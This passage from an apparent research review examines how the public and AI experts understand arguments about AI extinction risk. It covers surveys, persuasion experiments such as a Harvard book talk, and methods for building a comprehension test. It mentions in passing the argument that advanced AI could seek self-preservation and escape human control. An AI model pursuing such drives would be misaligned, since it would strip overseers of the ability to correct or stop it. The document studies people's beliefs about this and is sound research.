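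Newer tests have mostly added other topics. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a test that also covers generative AI, which produces text and images. Mehou, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave a test of generative AI literacy to 6,746 new students at two American universities. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test still in development, which is based on common misconceptions. The same approach could be used to test understanding of catastrophic risk, since people often misunderstand the arguments in similar ways, for example by assuming that a dangerous AI would have to hate people.

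According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers increasingly treat understanding AI's limitations and risks as a crucial part of AI literacy. But studies that include risk can confuse understanding with worry. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured "explicit AI risk awareness" by asking people to rate their concern about 12 kinds of risk from 1 to 5. Someone who was very concerned about all 12 would get the highest score regardless of how much they knew, while a privacy lawyer who knew the subject thoroughly but thought the danger small would get a low one.

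People can even lose points on a test for understanding part of the argument. In a quiz, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 respondents which statement best described the programmability of AI systems. The correct answer was "They are programmed by computer code", and one of the wrong ones was "They are programmed using data". Engineers do write code, but training on data shapes most of a chatbot's behaviour (the second step of the argument). A respondent who knew this would have good reason to choose the answer about data.

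### Do people who know more worry less?

Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people is one of the few that pair a scored AI test with a measure of fear. The test had 17 multiple-choice questions, and the average score was 12.6. Respondents then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements about fearing that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, make them lose their humanity, or make them lose the ability to connect with each other.

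Each extra correct answer on the quiz predicted 0.09 points less fear. The standard deviation of quiz scores was 2.28, so someone one standard deviation above average would be about 0.4 points less afraid than someone one standard deviation below. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.11, so quiz scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in fear.

Only the statement about AI turning against humans is close to the argument for catastrophe, and the combined score doesn't show whether knowledge was related to that fear. Someone could score high on fear because she expected people to spend all day talking to chatbots.

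The low scorers were also more willing to use AI, the study's main subject. Tully and colleagues found this in most of their studies and in a comparison of 27 countries. A later reanalysis of their data on past AI use found no clear link for text tools such as chatbots, but the link remained strong for other tools. Tully and colleagues think the link exists because people who know little about AI find it magical. When AI writes a funny story, these people may think it has a sense of humour, whereas people who know more think of patterns in data.

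The same explanation might account for some of the fear. A person who believes that chatbots have feelings can easily imagine them resenting us. If she learns that they work by finding patterns, she may stop being afraid, but she has only given up a bad reason for fear. The four-step argument does not require AI to have feelings, so hearing it might make her just as worried as before.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever one reads, could also explain part of the result. Low scorers agreed more that AI was magical, that it filled them with awe, that its products made life easier and that they feared it. All these statements were worded so that agreement raised the score for the attitude being measured. If people who know less are more prone to acquiescence, they would appear both more enthusiastic and more afraid. Acquiescence can't fully explain their answers, because low scorers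 rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey also suggests that people with technical training worry less. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all 13 of the survey's AI problems as less important than other respondents did, including failures of critical AI systems that could kill a tenth of humanity. But a degree is a rough measure of knowledge, and these respondents may worry less because they know more about AI, because they like technology, or because they earn their living from it.

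No published study seems to pair a scored test of AI knowledge with a separate question about extinction. Climate research shows that different kinds of knowledge can be related to concern in opposite ways, so even a study that tested people on how AI works would not show whether those who understand the argument for catastrophe are more worried by it.

### What AI experts know about the argument

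Field's survey comes closer to measuring this kind of knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but also about 100 doctoral students and some professional contacts. Field also invited AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. About 10 percent of those invited took part. Roughly two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

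The experts rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety, choosing from "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
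| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it is the third step of the argument for catastrophe. Only 21 percent of the experts said they knew it well or a fair amount. The paper's summary incorrectly describes this figure as the share who had heard of it.

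People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63 percent of the experts surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of those who agreed had presumably met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. Experts also don't know every term in their own field. Forty-one percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

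Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

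The evidence for this is weak, partly because the sample is small. With 111 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (29 percent compared with 41 percent), but the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 20 points.

A handful of safety researchers could also produce most of the correlation. Their published averages fit a group of only seven people, who mostly came from the safety fellowship and so probably knew the terms well. They rated the claim that the risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. Suppose that they made up 8 percent of the sample and rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence 2.4 points higher than the others did, on a scale from 0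 to 4. Suppose also that familiarity had no connection with belief among the others. With standard deviations of 1.35 for familiarity and 1.19 for belief, the correlation in the whole sample would be

*r* = −(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19.

The 2.4 and the 1.35 are guesses that fit the published percentages, so this shows only what could have happened. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether the link exists among ordinary machine-learning experts.

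If it does, concern may have come before knowledge. A researcher who is already worried about catastrophe has a reason to read about it and will learn the terms. One who reads a single essay and finds it silly will probably stop there, and may never come across the term "scalable oversight".

The choice of terms also matters, because all four come from the AI safety literature and none from its critics. People who know the most astrology terms probably believe in astrology more than average, and people who know the most immunology terms probably trust vaccines more, but neither correlation shows whether the subject is sound. A fairer survey would also cover the critics' ideas, such as reasons to expect slow progress, and might show that the least worried experts know those best.

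Field also ran a small experiment to test cause and effect. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a field.

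### The reasons people give

None of these surveys shows how ordinary people reason about extinction. Rethink Priorities came closer by analyzing people's own explanations for disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Of the 1,101 Americans surveyed, 342 disagreed.

The most common reason, which 36 percent gave, was that other problems were more important. Twenty-two percent said that AI was not a threat yet. People could give either reason, for example by writing "climate change is more urgent", whether they understood the argument well or had never thought about it.

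Some other reasons suggest a misunderstanding. About 9 percent said that AI would stay under human control, some of them reasoning that it can only do what people program it to do. Five percent said that AI was not capable of causing harm, typically because it wasn't sentient or had no emotions. Two people (0.6 percent) said that it has no body. Together, these answers make up only about one in seven, and some were not mistaken. A few of the people who mentioned control meant that governments would regulate AI, which is a real objection to the argument's last step.

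Rethink Priorities did not sort the reasons given by people who agreed with the statement, but noted that many just repeated that AI was a risk. One wrote that AI "has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". The sceptics may therefore have given more specific reasons than the believers. They may also have felt more need to explain why they rejected such a reasonable-sounding statement. Without the same analysis for both groups, we can't tell which understood the subject better.

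People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. A respondent who dislikes alarming headlines might reject the statement at once and think of climate change only when asked why in the next question. If someone then persuaded her that AI was more urgent than climate change, she might find another reason for rejecting it.

Short answers can also be hard to interpret. When Field asked the experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. The expert may have known that the real argument doesn't depend on consciousness, or may have thought it does and dismissed it for that reason.

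### Feeling informed

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in detail how some of the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations.

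Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same for political policies in 2013, and reported that people's opinions became more moderate after they tried to explain how a policy would work. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with larger samples. Their participants also reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but did not become more moderate. People who discover that they can't explain how AI could cause a catastrophe might therefore become humbler about their understanding without becoming less worried or less dismissive.

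*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), a later study by Fernbach and colleagues, surveyed a representative sample of American adults. The strongest opponents of these foods scored lowest on a test of science and genetics but rated their own understanding of the foods highest. The results were similar in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change, so the pattern does not hold for strong opinions on science in general.

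The test may also have missed the knowledge that mattered to some opponents. A farmer who opposes genetically modified crops because a few companies own the seeds could know a lot about seed ownership and still do badly on questions about genes.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of AI extinction. Field's survey can't show this because the experts only rated themselves. Hornberger and colleagues collected roughly the right data, but on AI in general. Their 1,465 students took the scored test and rated statements about their own understanding, such as "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI", and about their views of AI, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". Confidence did not always match knowledge, since the American students were the most confident but the German students tended to score higher.

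An analysis of that data could show whether the students who most strongly called AI dangerous also overestimated their knowledge the most. It should also examine the students who most strongly disagreed, because people who dismiss a danger can be overconfident too. The result would still apply only to students and to a vague idea of danger.

### Relying on experts

A person who can't explain the argument for AI extinction risk may still have a good reason to believe its conclusion. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts is often more rational than judging for oneself, because an amateur is more likely to be wrong. Someone who has heard that many leading AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously therefore has some evidence that it is serious.

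This becomes much harder when experts disagree. Field cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A layperson can't defer to both. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, suggested that a layperson can look at how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, whether they have something to gain, and how often they have been right before.

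Qualifications, incentives and track records are all difficult to use when judging experts on AI. Qualifications help only if a layperson knows which kind are relevant. A machine-learning professor may never have studied the argument for catastrophe, while a safety researcher may have chosen that career because she already believed it. Company executives may gain from making their products sound powerful, but may also lose from making them sound dangerous. Track records exist for shorter-term predictions, but not for predictions of human extinction.

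Counting experts works only if they reached their opinions independently. Suppose that each expert has a 60 percent chance of being right, that six say the danger is serious and three say it isn't, and that a layperson starts at even odds. If all nine judged independently, the odds that the danger is serious are (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1. If the six are repeating one teacher's opinion, they count as one expert against three, and the odds fall to (0.6 / 0.4)⁻², or about 0.44 to 1, so the majority is probably wrong. AI researchers who worry about catastrophe often read the same essays, and many of those who dismiss it may have taken their view from the same few colleagues.

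Claims that most experts accept are safer to rely on. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but the overlap suggests that experts who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree that it deserves attention.

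Deferring to experts gives much less support to a confident forecast. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent, and many put it far higher or lower. A person who relies on the field as a whole should be about as uncertain as its researchers are as a group. If she is sure that AI will or won't destroy humanity, she needs a reason to trust some experts over others, and a good reason is hard to find without understanding at least part of their disagreement.

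## What people conclude after hearing the arguments

On 11 March 2026, 89 people at a Harvard book talk estimated the risk from AI before and after an hour of argument about it. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 percent to the 60–80 percent range. Some of them surely understood the subject better by the end, but people can also raise their estimates because a story frightened them or because they trust the person telling it.

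### An evening at Harvard

The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction by AI, summarised the book's case in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may grasp human values better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so the main speaker co-wrote both the book and the study.

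The main question took its wording from the AI Impacts survey of researchers and offered seven ranges to choose from. It also included an instruction to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore give a high answer to this question and a low one to the AI Impacts question.

The change in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose by 20 points because it could only jump from one midpoint to the next.

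The people who moved up were mostly those who had heard less about the subject before.

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

These groups are small. Nine of the 15 relative newcomers moved up, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. Only two of the self-described experts moved. Both moved down, which would happen a quarter of the time if moves up and down were equally likely. People also rated their own exposure, and only after the event.

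Before the event, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. If the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had heard more should have started with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who keep reading come across good objections. People who know little about AI risk but choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may also have been worried already.

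The audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not complete the second. Some of them may have left because the talk didn't convince them.

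People also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence (a correlation of 0.29), which they interpret as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident without teaching them much, and someone who had just learned a good counterargument might well become less sure.

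The study had no control group that answered both surveys but heard a talk on something else. It therefore can't show how much estimates would have changed just because people had thought about AI for an hour or seen the same question twice.

### Headlines and articles

Randomized experiments address this problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

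The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People can't have learned much of the four-step argument from five headlines, so a shift of this size doesn't require understanding. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, so some participants may simply have become warier of AI in general. In the third experiment, this effect was smaller, at 0.12 points, and the evidence for it was weaker.

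Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, as critics often complain. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because the catastrophe headlines lowered participants' ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

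The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points instead of another drop. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.29, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The headlines therefore probably did little to reduce concern about present harms, at least straight after people read them.

However, rating each harm separately is a weak test of distraction, because a person can give high ratings to everything. The critics also worry about what governments and funders pay attention to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves questions about funding and regulation open.

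Full articles leave more room for an argument, but their tone also affects what readers conclude. For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student who posted the results online under the first name Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or nothing. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing.

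Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect. Average support for regulating AI was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to be statistically clear. The dissertation used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the results, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

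### Arguments on both sides

No randomised experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared what people conclude after hearing the case for AI catastrophe, the case against it, or both. The closest is an informal poll that AI Impacts published in 2024. People estimated the risk, read either one of ten arguments for AI risk or a control text, and then estimated the risk again.

In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. Seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

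The counterarguments probably caused the reversal, but the two versions ran in separate rounds, so the people in them may have differed in other ways. If the counterarguments were responsible, people's views after a one-sided talk or article are a poor guide to what they would conclude after a fair debate. It is less clear that participants weighed the two sides, since they may have taken the mere presence of objections as a sign that the argument was weak.

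### What people name without prompting

Most people hear about AI risk from the news or friends rather than from an experimenter. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the subject, has tracked how far the idea has spread by asking about 300 American adults on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as "aware", but "technology" is considered too vague.

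The share of the US public aware of AI existential risk rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a further rise to 34 percent in 2026. With 300 people per survey, the margin of error for that 10-point rise is about 7 points, so it is probably real. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be due to chance.

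The group's author doubts that either figure, 24 or 34 percent, means much by itself. He calls the method rough and says some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. The title's claim about "the US public" also goes too far, because the Prolific sample was unrepresentative and the posts mention no adjustment for this.

Commenters on the December survey pointed out that someone can know about AI risk and still think three other dangers are more likely. The author replied that this would rarely matter, because people find extinction almost absurd and few have three other serious worries about it. But nearly everyone in Elsey and Moss's British survey listed three causes of extinction, so a well-informed person could easily leave AI out. The measure also counts people as aware of AI risk if they write "robots" because of a film they saw.

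The trend is fairly good evidence that more people now connect AI with extinction, but it doesn't show what they think the connection is.

### Messages that make people act

Persuading people of a danger also differs from getting them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

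Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only compares messages with one another. One theme has to come last, whether all 18 messages would prompt people to contact their representatives or none would. With three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can make a whole theme look weak, as happened with mental health. Respondents also reported only what they thought would move them to act.

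Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI. A respondent might instead have ranked extinction last because she thought it unlikely, or because she couldn't see how a petition would prevent it. In either case, she could have fully understood the argument. Johanna's frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk, so the subject can apparently prompt some action, even if jobs and children prompt more.

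### Why a change of mind may not be learning

Participants often guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. At Harvard, people heard a speaker warn of extinction, then answered the same questions a second time while he was still in the building. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the answers, although the survey was anonymous.

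One result from the AI Impacts poll looks like a demand effect. The control text argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, but AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI "might threaten humanity". Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 texts, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the risk. People may have been more willing to praise an argument than to change their estimates because of it.

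Trust can also change people's beliefs without their understanding the reasons. A listener may assume that a speaker invited by Harvard knows what he is talking about. The AI Impacts poll is consistent with this explanation, even though the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, and the median participant had started at 11 percent, so someone who trusted the experts would have had a reason to lower their estimate.

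Fear is harder to separate from understanding. Johanna found that people who felt more fear after reading also saw more risk, and concluded that fear was the main mechanism. But someone who follows an argument that she may die has good reason to be afraid, so understanding could have come before the fear.

People can also learn a great deal without becoming more worried. A man who expects robots to start hating their makers might hear the four-step argument, realise that nobody serious is predicting this, and lower his estimate of the risk because he finds the real argument less convincing than the film version. Field's experts, whose views hardly changed after they read warnings about advanced technology, may have understood the passages and rejected them. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

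### An experiment that could tell the difference

An experiment to separate learning from persuasion could have four steps:

1. Participants estimate the risk and take a scored test of how well they can describe the arguments on both sides.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person one of four texts of equal length: a sound argument for AI catastrophe, a flawed argument for it, an argument against it, or an article about AI that has nothing to do with catastrophe.
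3. Participants estimate the risk again and take a second version of the test.
4. A month later they answer once more, in a survey that looks unrelated to the first.

Specialists disagree about whether the argument's steps are true, so "sound" here means only that the conclusion would follow if they were. In the sound text, the third step explains why almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. The flawed text could replace that step with the claim that computers get faster every year and so will come to resent their owners, while keeping the same speaker, tone and ending. People who worry about AI catastrophe and people who dismiss it should both confirm beforehand that this is a bad argument.

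Suppose average estimates rise by 2 points after the unrelated article, 8 after the flawed argument and 11 after the sound one. The first 2 points come from thinking about AI or answering twice. Another 6 come from things the two arguments share, such as a trusted speaker or an alarming conclusion. Only the last 3 depend on the quality of the argument. The 6-point rise at Harvard could have been any mix of these three effects.

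Researchers could separate the shared causes with a few more random assignments. Half the participants would read a calm version of their text, and the rest would read a frightening one. Separate random halves would get a hint that the researchers expected estimates to fall, or first read a warning about what the speaker stood to gain, so some participants would get both. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a similar warning, telling some people about a chatbot's motives before it tried to change their minds.

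| If the shift comes from | The flawed argument should | The shift should also depend on | After a month it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | move people less than the sound one | how much of the argument people understood | mostly remain |
| A demand effect | work as well as the sound one | the hint about what researchers expect | vanish in a survey that looks unrelated |
| Trust in the speaker | work as well as the sound one | the warning about the speaker's motives | last as long as the trust does |
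| Fear | work as well as the sound one | whether the text is calm or frightening | fade with the feeling |

The argument against catastrophe would help detect participants whose risk estimates rise whatever they read. A fall in estimates after reading it wouldn't be enough to show learning, because participants could also lower their estimates out of trust in the speaker or a wish to please the researchers.

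If participants' beliefs shifted equally after the sound and flawed arguments, their new beliefs wouldn't be good evidence that they understood the subject. Those beliefs could still be sincere, because some participants might reason as carefully as they could and miss the flaw.

Test scores also need careful interpretation, because people who pay attention may both learn more and change their minds more, without the learning having caused the change. To help check this, the researchers could randomly choose half of those who had read the sound argument and, after the second test, give them a strong objection to one of its steps. People whose belief rests on the argument should become less worried, while people who just trust the speaker have less reason to.

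The follow-up matters because persuasion can fade quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted people's answers by 12.9 percentage points at first but by only 1.9 points at the follow-up. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a lasting belief doesn't necessarily reflect understanding. Ranney and Clark's climate experiment suggests that people can keep a belief after forgetting the reasons for it.

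Balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology moved readers in opposite directions. Averages could also hide that kind of split here, so the researchers should compare people with different politics and values as well.

All this takes a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

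people. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a set of experiments on stories that people write with an AI about policy risks, aimed for 300 people per group, enough to detect a *d* of 0.23. Four groups of that size would need 1,200 people. Testing whether the gap between the sound and flawed arguments is 0.23 standard deviations larger in the calm version than in the frightening one takes four times as many, or 4,800, before allowing for people who skip the follow-up. That is the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

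## How a comprehension test for AI risk could be built

Nobody seems to have published a validated test of how well people understand the arguments about AI catastrophe. Kestin and Soares, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, call public understanding of the risk "an emerging area of study". AI-literacy tests barely cover it, and the "risk awareness" scale in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* measures concern rather than understanding. Researchers who want to separate learning from persuasion will therefore have to write their own scored test that measures understanding separately from agreement. They can borrow most of the method from Kahan's climate test and from about thirty years of research on how people think about dangers such as radon.

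### Deciding what to test

If understanding climate science meant knowing what a climate researcher has to know, nearly everyone would score zero, as Kahan points out in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an “Ordinary climate science intelligence” assessment*. He aimed instead for the knowledge that would help an ordinary person make decisions as a homeowner or a voter. For AI, a similar level would be the ability to follow a debate between a worried expert and a sceptical one. A listener would need to know:

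- what the claim says (for instance, that a catastrophe is possible, not that it is certain)
- the steps of the argument for it
- the main objections, and which step each one denies
- which conclusions follow from which premises.

The steps depend on whose version of the argument the test uses. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the argument before listing the holes she sees in it. Her outline starts from the premise that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, which the four-step version doesn't state separately. She lists three reasons people give for this premise: goal-directed systems are useful, for example economically; training may produce them even if nobody intends it to; and "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more over time. A test for the public should leave out coherence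 arguments, because someone could follow a debate well without having heard of them.

Some people worry about an AI catastrophe for reasons other than rogue AI. One AI expert in Field's survey thought the top misconception was that the risk comes from rogue AI, and believed it comes instead from harms to society that build up slowly, such as fake news and rising inequality. A respondent who had learned only that argument would do badly on a test about rogue AI, so the instructions should say that the questions are about the argument that AI systems could escape human control.

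### Replacing "scientists believe"

Kahan could begin his items with "Climate scientists believe that" because scientific bodies had published what climate scientists had found. AI researchers are too divided for that. In Field's survey, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and the average answer was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint. Thirty-five percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42 percent agreed that AI better at research than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. A true-or-false item such as "AI researchers believe that advanced AI will have goals of its own" therefore has no right answer. Adding "most" would turn it into a question about survey results, and Field's 111 volunteers are too few to settle it.

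Test items could instead begin "Those who argue that AI is an existential risk claim that". The answers can then be checked against what these people have written, and a sceptic can answer correctly without agreeing with them. For example, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce the risk, says that the worry is about AI that is very good at reaching its goals, not AI that is evil, conscious or built into robots. It compares such an AI to people who build a dam and flood an anthill, although they don't hate ants.

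That page is evidence of what worried people think, but not of who is right. It also lists the idea that machines can't have goals as a myth, though more than a third of Field's experts expected AI without goals of its own. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the institute uses "goals" in a narrow sense that applies even to a heat-seeking missile. But a test author who copied the whole list of myths into the answer key could mark a serious objection as a mistake.

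Even the verb needs care, because "claim" may sound doubtful to some readers and "point out" would imply that whatever followed was true. A pilot could test whether the choice between "claim" and "argue" affects answers by randomly assigning each verb to half the sample.

The test also needs items about critics' arguments, beginning "Some critics reply that". The word "some" is necessary because one critic may think that AI will never become powerful enough to be dangerous, while another expects it to become powerful but easy to control. Field used a language model to extract objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. He then turned the nine most common objections into statements. A test author could start from such a list, because if she relied on her own memory she would be more likely to favour the objections she finds easiest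 to answer.

If-then items don't need a source. A respondent might have to say whether the argument would still work if AI progress stopped next year, which anyone who knows the argument can work out. However, people tend to judge an argument more valid when they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If-then items also favor people who are good at logic puzzles. Both problems are smaller with attributed items, but those are easier to answer from memory, so a good test would include all three types.

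### Finding plausible wrong answers

A test question measures little if its wrong answers are so silly that nobody chooses them. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), by M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues, describes a way to find out what people really think. A mental model is the set of ideas a person uses to understand how a danger works. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* (LePrevost, Blanchard and Cope, 2011) lists five steps in the approach, of which a test author needs only the first three: set out what experts know, interview ordinary people, and give a questionnaire to a larger group. The other two steps are to draft a message about the risk and test it.

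The interviews begin with very general questions, because a specific one can give away the answer. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s that opened with "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole and aerosol cans, and rarely mentioned energy use. If the interviewers had started by asking about power stations, they might never have learned that people were confusing climate change with the ozone hole.

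After the opening question, interviewers encourage people to say more about what they have raised, and ask about particular points only when people have nothing to add. They don't correct mistakes or supply missing words, a restraint that subject experts find especially hard. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against group discussions because people tend to hold back beliefs that the others don't share. New beliefs usually become rare after 10 to 15 interviews. At least two people then independently sort the answers into categories, and 70 percent agreement is relatively good when there are many categories.

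Interviews often reveal beliefs that surprise the experts. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, people interviewed about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, assumed that it contaminated a home for a long time, as toxic waste would. The problem is actually easy to fix. A radon specialist who wrote a test's wrong answers without interviewing anyone might not have thought of this misconception.

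An interviewer could start by asking, "What have you heard about AI and the future of humanity?" *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) mentions a similar study, in which researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts about how they saw AI.

A test author could base some of the wrong answers on remarks from earlier surveys. Some people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement thought AI was harmless because it wasn't sentient or had no body, and the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* had robots in mind. She could write wrong answers in which AI must become conscious, hate people or have a robot body before it is dangerous. The follow-up questionnaire would show how common each idea is, and she could drop any that hardly anyone holds.

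Some wrong answers should appeal to people who are worried about AI and others to people who aren't. For example, when Kahan asked whether the 2000s were warmer than the 1990s, he expected news of a slowdown in warming to lead climate sceptics in particular to answer "false".

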